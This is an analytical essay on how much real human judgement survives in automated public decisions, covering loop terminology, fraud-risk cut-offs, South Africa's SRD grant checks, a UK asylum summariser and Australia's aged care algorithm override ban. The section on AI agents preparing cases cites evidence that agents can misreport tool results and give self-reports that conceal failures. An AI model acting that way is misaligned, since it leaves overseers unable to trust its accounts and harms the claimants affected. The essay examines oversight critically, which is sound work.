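The totals are equal even though the two systems would treat some students very differently. Dutch officials used to judge whether a student's parents were unwilling to pay, which could affect the size of the grant. In the alternative system an official would still judge this, but in the Dutch system she could only accept or reject the computer's answer.

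The label "screen-level" has a similar problem. Bovens and Zouridis describe human involvement in such a bureaucracy as "partial", yet they also report that after 1986 the computer decided "without any input from the officials at all". Officials only did the typing, and four separate scores would show this with a 0 for gathering and a 2 for everything else.

Even four scores leave out how the functions affect one another. In the Dutch case, once the computer printed decisions from templates, the agency had to sort its decisions into fixed categories. It could then standardise the assessment, and after that the data it collected. Automating the last function therefore changed the three before it. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reports a related criticism by Dekker and Woods, that lists of levels assume technology can simply take over a human's part while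 the rest of the work stays as it was. Parasuraman and his co-authors note in their abstract that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, but an agency that scores each function separately could easily overlook this.

A low score is not necessarily good, either. Before computers, Dutch officials sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The computer ended such decisions, but its designers then had to interpret the rules themselves, and an administrative court rejected the way they had programmed the travel expenses rule.

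Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large agencies that decide thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. They expect automation to be easiest where the law has an if-then form, which Pryce's age condition has but "substantial need" lacks.

### What "over the loop" means

Many guidance documents use terms such as "human in the loop" instead of numbers, and they disagree on what the terms mean, partly because of the terms' history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to provide input that helps train the model.

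*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, illustrates the labels with a model that classifies a hospital patient as ineligible for emergency care. If a nurse is in the loop, she weighs the output with the patient's history and symptoms and decides herself whether the patient is eligible. If she is on the loop, she considers the output and overrides it when she thinks it is wrong. If she is over the loop, the software sends her its preliminary determination, and she "reviews and approves or overrides the model's output before any action is taken".

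The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses "over the loop" for a much more distant role. The person over the loop is "setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance" and may never see a particular patient. The person in the loop approves each decision, and the person on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases.

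*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the Fraunhofer Institute's assessment catalogue, grades systems as under "human control" or as having a human in, on or out of the loop, but has no "over the loop" level. Under human control, the software only assists and people are involved in all decisions. With a human in the loop, people are involved in most decisions and can correct the others afterwards. With a human on the loop, they mainly supervise. An automated lending decision counts as on the loop if somebody can override it later, and as out of the loop if nobody can.

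The confusion extends to working software for city planning. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) defines "human in the loop" as an AI that does a task by itself and passes exceptions to a person, which Darapaneni and colleagues would call "on the loop". The paper uses "AI in the loop" for its own design, in which a planner does the work with the AI's help.

The next table applies four sets of definitions to Lind's system and to a second system that sends refusals automatically and has a manager review the monthly totals.

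| Source | Lind must approve each letter | Letters go out, and a manager reviews totals |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie and colleagues | Over the loop | No exact match; full automation is closest |
| Poretschkin and colleagues | Human control, or arguably in the loop | On the loop if staff can correct refusals later, otherwise out of the loop |
| Darapaneni and colleagues | In the loop | Over the loop |
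| Baum and Laux | In the loop | On the loop |

The catalogue's classification of Lind's system is uncertain because it describes systems at both of its first two levels as needing human confirmation. The conflicting definitions of "over the loop" are a more serious problem, because an agency could cite a published definition to apply that label to either system, even though only one of them requires an official to act on Pryce's refusal.

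The most practical solution is Baum and Laux's test, which depends only on whether a decision can take effect if the person does nothing. An outsider can usually tell this from a description of the process. An agency that published the answer, along with what the person has to do and when, would have little need for the label.

### Two offices with the same grade

Suppose two offices use Lind's software. In the first, officials read the medical notes before they confirm a refusal. In the second, they look at the recommendation and confirm it within a minute, as Lind did. Both offices are at level 5, have the same scores on the four functions, and get the same loop label under any one set of definitions.

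This happens because the scales grade the procedure as designed. In the Fraunhofer catalogue, by Poretschkin and colleagues, developers assign and justify the level of autonomy they want for an application, which they can do before any official has used it. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as in the loop "however routine" it is. They add a second dimension, whether a person forms her judgement independently of the system or through it, and this might well separate the two offices. But a grader would have to know how the officials actually work to apply it.

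Researchers who study operators have found the same limit. In a reply to another researcher about whether levels of automation help designers, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks, recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and how long they take, not just whether the software has an approval step. Both offices have an approval step, but Pryce's medical notes could change the result only in the first.

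## Judgement exercised before an official sees the case

If every official in Lind's agency read the medical notes before confirming a refusal, it would help claimants like Pryce. But the officials could still judge only the claims that reach them, from the material the software shows them. Designers and managers have already decided which claims reach officials and what the software shows. Some governments publish registers of their algorithms, and an entry reading "a human makes the final decision" could be accurate for every system described below.

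### The target, the data and the cut-off

In another invented example, an agency pays housing benefit to 10,000 people and wants to find overpayments. Its analysts build a model that gives each claimant a risk score from 0 to 100, and investigators look into everyone who scores above a cut-off. They interview each of these claimants, read all the papers and decide for themselves whether the agency paid too much.

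Before any of this, the analysts had to choose what the model would predict. If they chose overpayments of any kind, the model will probably pick out people whose earnings change from week to week, because they make more honest mistakes. A model that predicts deliberate fraud may pick out different people. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, which is mainly about how AI affects major life choices, Ji (2026) argues that authority often begins before the final decision, when "need becomes a predicted cost" or an opportunity becomes a threshold.

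The analysts also had to find data, and they know whether a past claimant was overpaid only if someone investigated. If earlier investigators concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, the records will show more overpayments there. Santoro describes a similar loop in his hypothetical city, where police patrol the areas with the most recorded incidents and so record more incidents in them.

Finally, a manager sets the cut-off.

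| Cut-off | People investigated | Overpayments found | People investigated who owe nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 70 | 900 | 180 | 720 |
| 60 | 2,000 | 260 | 1,740 |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 triples the number of people under investigation, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Of the 600 extra people, 90 (15%) were overpaid. Lowering it to 60 adds another 1,100 people, of whom only about 7% were overpaid.

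Suppose an investigation costs the agency £100 and each overpayment it finds brings back £1,000. An investigation then pays for itself if the chance of an overpayment is above 10%, so the manager should choose 70. But this calculation assumes that an investigation costs an innocent person nothing. If the manager values that person's worry and lost time at £100, and *p* is the chance of an overpayment, an investigation is worthwhile only if

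1,000 × *p* > 100 + 100 × (1 − *p*).

This requires *p* to be above about 18%. People who score between 70 and 80 no longer qualify, so the cut-off should be 80. Whether the agency investigates 300 people or 900 therefore depends on how much it objects to investigating innocent people. The investigators don't make that decision, however much freedom they have in each case.

Santoro separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political errors, where nobody with the authority to decide how to weigh competing values has done so. A cut-off that an analyst picks to match the number of available investigators could easily be a political error, even if the model works perfectly. The register entry would be the same whether the cut-off was 60, 70 or 80. To understand the system, a reader would need to know what it predicts, where its data came from, who can move the cut-off and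 how many people are on each side of it.

### Triage

Agencies also use scores for triage, the automated sorting that determines which cases an official examines and how closely. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) consider processes that combine automated and manual stages, and raise five complications for Article 22 of the GDPR. One is that a process may have adequate human input in general but none for some people.

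Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims. Officials properly examine 8,000 of them, and software refuses the other 2,000 because the claimants' records don't match. The agency can truthfully report that a person examines 80% of claims. But suppose 1,000 of the claimants are self-employed, with tax records that are often a year behind, and the software refuses 700 of them. Then 70% of self-employed claimants get no human examination, compared with 14% of everyone else. Article 22 gives its right to each person, so a self-employed claimant refused by the software could reasonably argue that her decision was no less automated because officials examined other people's claims.

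Binns and Veale also ask where in such a process the decision takes place. If software puts a claim in a low-priority pile and an official refuses it six months later, the refusal looks like the decision. Under the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, a score can itself be the decision if someone else draws strongly on it, but a triage score might affect only how long the claimant waits or how suspiciously an official reads the file.

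Both effects matter greatly in immigration. *The Computer Says So* (Schwarzmann, 2024), a lawyer's comparison of recommendation tools in Britain, Canada and the United States, warns that a tool may flag an asylum application as suspicious, or give it a low priority so that the applicant waits months or years. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has used algorithms to sort visa applications into streams and to detect sham marriages. Even if an official decides every application, an applicant who is made to wait gets no signed letter saying so, and therefore has no obvious decision to challenge.

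According to Schwarzmann, Canada's immigration department bans tools that automate refusals. This is a substantial protection, since an officer has to take responsibility for each refusal. But the ban doesn't settle how a tool may sort applications before an officer sees them. If software approved the straightforward ones, for example, officers would see only those it had not approved, and might come to regard all of them as doubtful.

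An entry about the final decision covers only the cases that reach a person. For triage, the register would also need to record what share of cases never reach a person, broken down by group, and what happens to those cases.

### Refusal first, a person on appeal

South Africa has applied automatic checks to millions of people through its Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. The grant now pays R370 a month to about 8 million people (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). People apply online to the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA). The Citizen, a South African newspaper, described the initial process as "fully automated", with a tribunal of independent professionals to hear appeals.

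SASSA checks in two ways whether an applicant's income is within the limit of R624 a month. It looks for the applicant in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and it asks the banks how much money the applicant received that month. If the results differ, SASSA uses the one from the banks.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules in the High Court in Pretoria. In January 2025, the judge held in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) that both checks were unfair and unreasonable. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people remained on them after their circumstances had changed. The bank check treated every deposit as income, but *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*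 (Wits University, 2026) explains that a deposit may be a temporary loan or somebody else's money. The judge held that "income" in the regulations means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so under that definition the automated check had been applying a different test from the one in the law.

A person hearing the appeal might have corrected this, but the regulations said that an appellant "may not submit any evidence or information" that SASSA did not have when the person applied. The online application didn't let people upload anything it hadn't asked for. For example, a woman's brother might send R700 through her account for their mother's funeral. The bank would report the R700 and SASSA would refuse the grant. She couldn't submit the undertaker's bill on appeal, so the tribunal would see only the same R700. The tribunal could change the result, but only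 on the evidence SASSA already had. An assessor in Australian aged care has the opposite role, supplying the evidence without being allowed to change the result.

The state conceded in court that the appeal process needed to be broader. To fix this, Judge Twala deleted the word "not" from the rule that appellants may not submit new evidence. He also ruled against online-only applications and both automated checks.

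George Herald (2024) reported that the authorities approved roughly 112,000 of about 10 million appeals in a financial year, or about 1%. This low rate is little evidence that the original refusals were sound, because a tribunal that cannot receive contrary evidence will reject nearly every appeal whether the refusals were right or wrong.

Separate evidence points to many wrong exclusions. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, surveyed 900 people who had not received the grant in at least one of three months, and judged that an average of 76% each month met the criteria. The researchers work for the institute that brought the case. They also surveyed only people below a poverty line, so the figure is not an error rate for all refusals. Even so, it suggests that the appeal system was not correcting most mistakes.

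The state's best argument is about scale. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that its lawyers claimed staff could never replace an online system reaching 15 million people a month. The applicants' lawyer put the number of appeals at a million a month. Spending five minutes on each appeal would alone require more than 500 full-time staff, so the state is right that officials cannot interview everyone. Its lawyers added that refused applicants learn the reason and can correct the relevant database. That might help someone whom the student aid database still lists years after a course ended, but not the woman with the R700, because the bank's figure is accurate and only the interpretation is wrong.

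The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. According to Damons, it had not ruled by 25 November. The appeal suspended the High Court's order, as Daily Maverick (2026) reports, and SASSA has contracts with six banks to run means tests until the end of July 2027.

A human would have made the final decision for anyone who appealed. But the register entry would leave out everyone who was refused and did not appeal, as well as the fact that the human was barred from receiving new evidence.

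### Choosing what the official reads

Software can also affect a decision by selecting or rewriting the evidence. Asylum officials in Britain rely heavily on interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office has tried out a tool that summarises them using a large language model, a system that generates text. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the tool follows "the 'human in the loop' principle", because officials cannot use it by itself to make a decision.

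Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. This implies that reviews took about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. Staff logged the times themselves, for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. Of the users who answered a survey, 23% were not fully confident in the remaining summaries, but only 26 answered, so that is about six people. The summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple.

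The Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions. A sample of decisions from each group did about equally well in quality checks, and none of the users it interviewed thought the summary had influenced them. But the specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to cause a bad decision. If an office used the tool without that screening and the error rate stayed the same, about 90 of every 1,000 cases would have a faulty summary. The interviews are also weak evidence, because officials can't report the influence of a fact they never read.

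Suppose an applicant mentions on page 38 of the transcript that the police came to her sister's house last month to look for her, and the summary omits this. An official who rereads the whole transcript will find it, but the tool will have saved little time. If the official instead uses the summary to refresh her memory, she may refuse the claim because she sees no sign that the police are still interested in the applicant.

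EIN, an immigration law website, reports a legal opinion that objects to the tool because it creates new text for the official to consider, rather than just indexing or organising the sources. The opinion makes the same objection to a second Home Office tool, which searches and summarises information about applicants' home countries. That tool saved 37 minutes per case. Its design seems safer in one respect, because it gives references and officials still need to open the full country document.

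*Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament in March 2026 by a Home Office minister (Norris, 2026), described both tools as pilots. If the summariser goes into general use, the usual register entry would be the same whether an official reads 50 pages or a summary. To show the difference, the entry would have to state whether the official also reads the original, whether the summary links to it, and who looks for errors.

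### Agents that prepare a whole case

An official can at least compare a summary with its source. An AI agent's work is harder to check because the agent chooses many of its own steps. An agent preparing Pryce's claim might retrieve his tax record, search for his medical notes, pick out the relevant entries, calculate his score and draft the letter.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that agents produce intermediate steps faster than a supervisor can meaningfully review them, and that reviewing only the output misses errors. An agent may use a tool with the wrong settings or misreport what the tool returned, and the mistake carries through later steps. If the agent searches for Pryce's notes under the wrong date of birth, it may find nothing and record "no evidence of difficulty with cooking". The draft refusal could still be clear and consistent, so Lind would have no reason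 to question it unless she knew the search had failed.

If a claim takes 20 steps and each is correct 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 will be correct only about 82% of the time. Checking every step would take Lind 20 minutes at one minute each, five minutes longer than reading the file herself.

She could ask the agent for a report on its work, but the paper cites evidence that such reports can be misleading and can conceal failures. The agent could instead ask her to approve each step, though the paper warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Much of the paper's direct evidence about agents comes from software developers, some of whom assume that an agent will do what its plan describes. Benefits officials may behave differently, but they are unlikely to have more time than developers do.

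Santoro proposes deciding in advance what a system may optimise, when it must hand a case to a person and when it must pause. These limits would probably help more than another approval button. They would also give more of the judgement to whoever writes them, so a register should record them, along with the steps the agent takes without approval and the steps an official can inspect afterwards.

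### The comparison with a paper office

A defender of these systems could reply that officials have always depended on other people's preparation. In a paper office, a receptionist decides who gets an appointment, a clerk assembles the file and writes a covering note, and a manual lists which documents count. Any of them can leave out the fact that matters. Schwarzmann proposes replacing "human in the loop" with "chain of decision-making" to reflect human involvement at every stage. That phrase would describe a paper office just as well.

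The reply is correct that preparation by others does not make a decision improper. Software even has an advantage over a receptionist's habits, because an agency can rerun it on 10,000 old files with a different cut-off and see who would be affected.

But a clerk who misunderstands "income" affects only the claims she handles. Another clerk may understand it correctly, and somebody may notice that similar claims are getting different answers. SASSA's bank check applied the same interpretation of "income" to every applicant, so there was no such inconsistency to notice.

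People in a paper office can also talk to each other. Lind can ask the clerk why the medical notes are missing, and a clerk who is uneasy about a refusal can mention it even if the manual has no procedure for it. Applicants for South Africa's other grants can get help from staff at a SASSA office, so an applicant could explain to them that the R700 was for a funeral.

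## Australian aged care: an assessor who may not change the result

When older Australians ask for help at home, a trained assessor asks about their health and daily life and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. An algorithm then uses the answers to calculate how much funding they should receive. Since 1 November 2025, neither the assessor nor the official who makes the legal decision has been allowed to change that result for ongoing home support, even if both think it is wrong.

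### From answers to a funding level

The money comes from the Support at Home programme. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight classifications for ongoing services, each with a quarterly budget. People who need more care get a higher classification. Short-term classifications include a Restorative Care Pathway, which mainly pays for services such as physiotherapy, and an End-of-Life Pathway for people with three months or less to live.

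According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical assessors can carry out home support assessments, and clinical assessors can carry out comprehensive ones. They may also use any of eleven clinically validated tools in the IAT, such as tests of memory and mobility.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happens next. It is a bundle of internal emails and briefings that the department released under freedom of information law. The algorithm uses three layers of information in turn: what the person can and cannot do, how well their needs are already being met, and "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others like it.

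Two women who cannot shower without help look the same in the first layer. If one lives with a daughter who helps her every morning, they differ in the second. If the other woman has also begun to forget her medication, they might differ further in the third.

The third layer consists of regression equations, which combine several factors into one number. Such an equation usually has the form

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

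where each *x* is a fact about the person and each *b* is the weight that fact carries. The assessor supplies the *x*s. Other people settled the *b*s before she arrived, using data from earlier assessments. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts estimated how much support people would need from their assessment answers. If so, the algorithm is partly a generalisation from professional judgement.

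The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that the department told a reporter it was "not aware of AI being used" in these assessments. That may well be right, since the algorithm applies fixed rules and does not appear to learn from new cases by itself. Whether the algorithm counts as AI makes little difference to an applicant, who still gets the level it calculates.

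### The instruction of 31 October 2025

Assessors had expected to be able to correct the algorithm's results. HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reported that new guidance reversed the department's earlier position with little notice. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, later called the outcome a betrayal of what the group had intended, according to HelloCare (2026).

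The government apparently decided to remove the override long before officials finished the guidance. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the decision came before the 2024–25 budget of May 2024. The released emails show officials still discussing example scenarios and draft instructions in the second half of October 2025.

On 31 October, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department prepared to phone the organisations that employ assessors. Its talking points stated that if an assessor planned to recommend ongoing home support, the result "must be accepted by the assessor". An accompanying email told assessors not to use the override function to move somebody from level 3 to level 4, for example.

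| What the assessor finds | What can happen |
|---|---|
| The person needs more ongoing help than the level pays for | The assessor accepts the level |
| The person has three months or less to live | She can override the result to recommend the End-of-Life Pathway |
| A short period of therapy could restore some independence | She can override it to recommend restorative care |
| The person needs residential care and no ongoing home support | She can override it to recommend residential care |
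| Somebody made an error in the assessment | The deciding official requests a correction within 42 days |
| The applicant disagrees with the level | The applicant asks for a review in writing within 28 days |

Assessors can also override the result to recommend transition care, another short-term service. These exceptions all move people to a different kind of care, and none lets an assessor change how much ongoing help someone gets at home. The prepared answer about First Nations people was also no, although assessors should consider culturally appropriate tools during the assessment.

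The portal still has an override function. The contents list of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) includes instructions for overriding to restorative care and to the End-of-Life Pathway. Assessors who use the function must give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use from 1 November and to raise any departures from the guidance with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted. Those contracts are worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from Australia's national auditor (ANAO), so the organisations have good reason to keep their assessors from overriding. Rare overrides would therefore not be evidence that assessors agree with the results.

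### The legal reason

The department did not present the ban as a matter of policy. It told assessment organisations that the law left no choice.

An assessor gathers the information, but an official called an assessment delegate makes the legal decision on the level, under section 78 of the Aged Care Act. The delegate has to follow criteria, methods or procedures in the rules made under the Act. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 contains the criteria for each level. In the department's view, these criteria are "prescriptive" and do not allow a delegate to approve any ongoing level except the one the algorithm produced.

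An opposition senator who sits on the committee that examined the rules disagrees. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, pointed out that section 81-10 does not mention overriding assessments, and did not recall anyone suggesting to the committee that guidelines would prevent overrides.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because criteria that lead to exactly one level rule out the others even if they don't mention overrides. Similarly, a law that grants a pension at 67 doesn't need a further clause to stop an official from granting one at 66.

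However, a departmental email of 19 October 2025 makes it less clear that the criteria lead to exactly one level. According to the email, the rules spell out the first two layers of the algorithm but omit the regression equations in the third. Somebody with only the published rules and a completed assessment could not always have worked out the level. The rules may still give legal force to a calculation whose details are elsewhere. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the result.

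Even if the department is right, section 81-10 is only the reason assessors have to comply. The government wrote the rules and could have included a power to depart from the calculated level in unusual cases.

### What the 2023 trial tested

The department's main evidence for the algorithm is that it is based on data from 22,002 assessments. Assessors completed them during a three-month pilot study that began in April 2023, mainly so that the department could refine the classification system.

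The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed the trial, looking at whether the data were complete, whether the assessment tools measured what they should, and whether the people assessed had unusually high or low needs. It did not examine the modelling that used the data.

The reviewers found that assessors used the Geriatric Depression Scale and the scales for urinary and faecal incontinence in fewer than 3% of assessments each, or fewer than about 660 people per scale. They thought this was probably because most people did not meet the criteria for those tests. Assessors also very rarely used two cognitive tools in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them of the tools' importance. A model can still learn a good deal from 600 people, but "over 22,000 assessments" overstates how much data the department had on depression or incontinence.

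Taylor Fry mainly judged whether the data could support a system that, in 2024–25, would operate "alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly". It called the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision "an important consideration". Its scope excluded whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It advised running a classification system for a period without affecting anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

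So the review is not evidence for or against the instruction of 31 October, because the reviewers answered a different question. Some critics have said that there was no trial at all. Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, the algorithm "was never trialled before rollout". That can be true even though there was a pilot in 2023, because the pilot tested the questions and collected data, and nobody seems to have tested the finished algorithm under the new Act with assessors unable to correct it.

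The department has since added that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. The changes may have improved the weights considerably, but a different study is needed to test whether results are better when assessors cannot override the algorithm. The department would need to record the level each assessor would have chosen, compare it with the calculated level, and follow up the people for whom the two differed.

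### Consistency and clinical judgement

The department wants people with similar characteristics and needs to receive the same funding. If assessors could choose the funding level, one might give a woman level 4, and a more generous or more easily persuaded assessor might give her level 5. With a fixed calculation, the same answers always produce the same level.

This guarantees only that the same answers produce the same level. If one assessor records that the woman can cook and another records that she needs help, the algorithm will give her different levels. The consistency of the whole system therefore depends on how reliably assessors fill in the form.

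The department also argues that clinical judgement remains important because assessors use it to decide which tools to apply and what to record. This is true, and it probably affects many results. But their judgement can affect the result only where the form has a place for it. An assessor may notice that a man who says he cooks every day has an empty fridge, and she can mark his answer about cooking accordingly. If she thinks his answers are all correct but the resulting level would still leave him unsafe, she can enter nothing more.

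In the Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and it did not use their qualitative observations. According to The Medical Republic's summary, the reply was that they were there to run the tool.

The department has also suggested that wrong results come from wrong inputs. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, said that this "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Wrong inputs could explain some cases, and an assessor who finds a mistaken answer can have it corrected. But if the result is wrong because a weight in the equations is too low, the assessor has no mistaken answer to correct.

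A ban on changing the output also gives assessors a reason to change the inputs. An assessor who is sure that a man needs level 5 might record that he cannot dress himself when he can do so slowly. No published evidence shows how often this happens. False entries would be hard to detect, and they would reduce the consistency the department wants and corrupt the data it uses to refine the algorithm. An open override with a written reason would at least leave a record of the disagreement.

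Open Forum argues that each of the eleven validated tools has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If an assessor used all eleven and each was right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eleven would be right only about 57% of the time. This exaggerates the problem, since assessors use a tool only where it is relevant and many small errors would not change the level. More seriously, Open Forum found no studies of how well such integrated assessments predict the services people go on to need. Without such studies, neither side can show that the algorithm is better or worse than an assessor.

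### What the review figures can show

Applicants who disagree with their level can ask the department to reconsider it. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition MP David Batt, reports 989 requests in the five months from 1 November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The monthly average rose from about 14 to nearly 200. Some of the increase may be due to a new programme with new levels, or to publicity about the algorithm.

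Aged Care Guide reports the outcomes of 541 requests, which may not cover the same months.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 59%. This is not a reliable estimate of the algorithm's overall error rate, because the people who request a review are those with the most reason to think something has gone wrong. Suppose the system made 80,000 decisions. If only 132 were wrong and everyone affected asked for a review, the error rate would be under 0.2%. If 8,000 were wrong and most of the people affected were too ill or tired to write a letter within 28 days, it would be 10%. Both rates are compatible with the same 132 successful reviews.

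The withdrawn requests add more uncertainty because some people may have withdrawn after accepting the explanation they were given, and others may have obtained a new assessment or given up.

A changed decision also doesn't necessarily show a fault in the algorithm, since the reviewer may have found that the assessor entered a wrong answer. If the reviewer has to apply the same criteria as the delegate, an affirmed decision shows that the level follows from the rules, but the person may still not have enough care. The low success rate of South Africa's grant appeals was hard to interpret for a similar reason.

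Still, 132 people had a decision changed, and the assessors who met them could not have changed it by choosing another level. To learn from these cases, the department could publish how many involved wrong answers, how many involved the calculation, and whether the level went up or down.

### Robodebt and the Ombudsman's report

Peter Willcocks, a government adviser on aged care, has likened the IAT to Robodebt, according to Aged Care Guide. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that began in 2015 and used tax records to claim back welfare payments. It spread a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights, although the payments depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

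For example, a man might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose his job, and truthfully report no income for the other half while he claimed benefits. His income for the year was $13,000, so the calculation assigned him an income of $500 for every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing. The government then told him he owed money unless he could prove otherwise.

The government eventually conceded that debts based on this averaging were unlawful, but it was slow to repair the damage. An Ombudsman's report, quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2021), noted that Services Australia, the agency responsible, was still developing its processes for identifying and refunding people during the investigation. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023.

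Robodebt is only partly comparable to aged care. Robodebt's calculation contradicted the law, whereas the IAT's result appears to be what the law requires. The Royal Commission's recommendations connect the two more strongly, because they were meant to apply to later automated systems as well.

The Ombudsman began investigating the IAT in April 2026 and published the findings on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations. The first was that people affected by an automated decision should be able to have it reviewed and to read a plain explanation of it, and that anyone should be able to see the rules and algorithms behind it. The second was that an organisation should check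 such decisions.

The Ombudsman concluded that the IAT was a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, in the departmental email of 19 October 2025, the writer had referred to recommendation 17.1 and said that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The writer was right that anyone with the equations could check them, but applicants and outside experts did not have them. The department did not release information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed the release but could not yet tell whether experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

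The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so it doesn't settle the dispute between the department and its critics about whether the levels are too low. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These deserve investigation, but providers chose them, and providers earn more when clients have larger budgets.

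The Ombudsman's case for a human override does not depend on the error rate. It is a defect if the law forbids an official to act when she can see that a result is clinically inappropriate, whether this happens to one person in ten or one in a thousand. The rate does affect how much the defect matters and how much it costs to fix.

### The override bill and the January 2027 route

In June 2026 the government was conducting a "rapid review" of how the system sets priorities, a task done by a separate algorithm. The Weekly SOURCE (2026), a trade publication, confirmed that the review would not cover human oversight. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, then introduced a bill to restore the override, with the Greens and Pocock as co-sponsors. The Senate passed it on 2 July, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*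 (2026).

According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the IAT had under-identified a person's needs or priority. They could not reduce someone's care because they thought the algorithm too generous. This protects applicants, but it means corrections could only add to costs. The department says that funding is limited, so more money for one person may mean a longer wait for another.

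The governing Labor Party opposed the bill and has a majority in the House of Representatives, which must pass the bill before it can become law. *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a petition by the partner of a person with a brain tumour, accuses the government of blocking the bill. The law had not changed when the Ombudsman reported in October.

The aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a different form of human oversight. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports the opposition's reply that only legislation would guarantee it. *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (CareVision, 2026) describes a plan under which clinical delegates could refer a complex case to the department when the result did not reflect the person's needs. The government expects to open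 a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Independent reviewers will also examine how the algorithms set levels and priorities, and are due to report in the first half of 2027.

The Ombudsman recommended a broader power for delegates to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which in a government response means that it has not agreed to act on it.

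A referral route would keep decisions more uniform, because a small group in the department could develop a common approach to unusual cases. It would also be slower, and its value depends on which cases count as "exceptional". If section 81-10 prevents a delegate from choosing another level, it presumably prevents the department's reviewers from doing so too, unless the government changes the rules or gives the reviewers a separate power.

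### Who decides the level

Section 78 gives the delegate formal authority over the classification, but she has no real authority over the level because she may approve only the one the algorithm produced. The assessor has neither kind of authority. She has some control over the facts, and a single answer could sometimes move a person from one level to the next, but she cannot decide how much each fact counts. The people who wrote the criteria and set the weights have real authority over that.

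In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can regain real authority by finding out more, so the model does not quite cover this arrangement. An assessor who spent a whole day with every applicant would have far more information than the algorithm uses, but would still have to accept its result.

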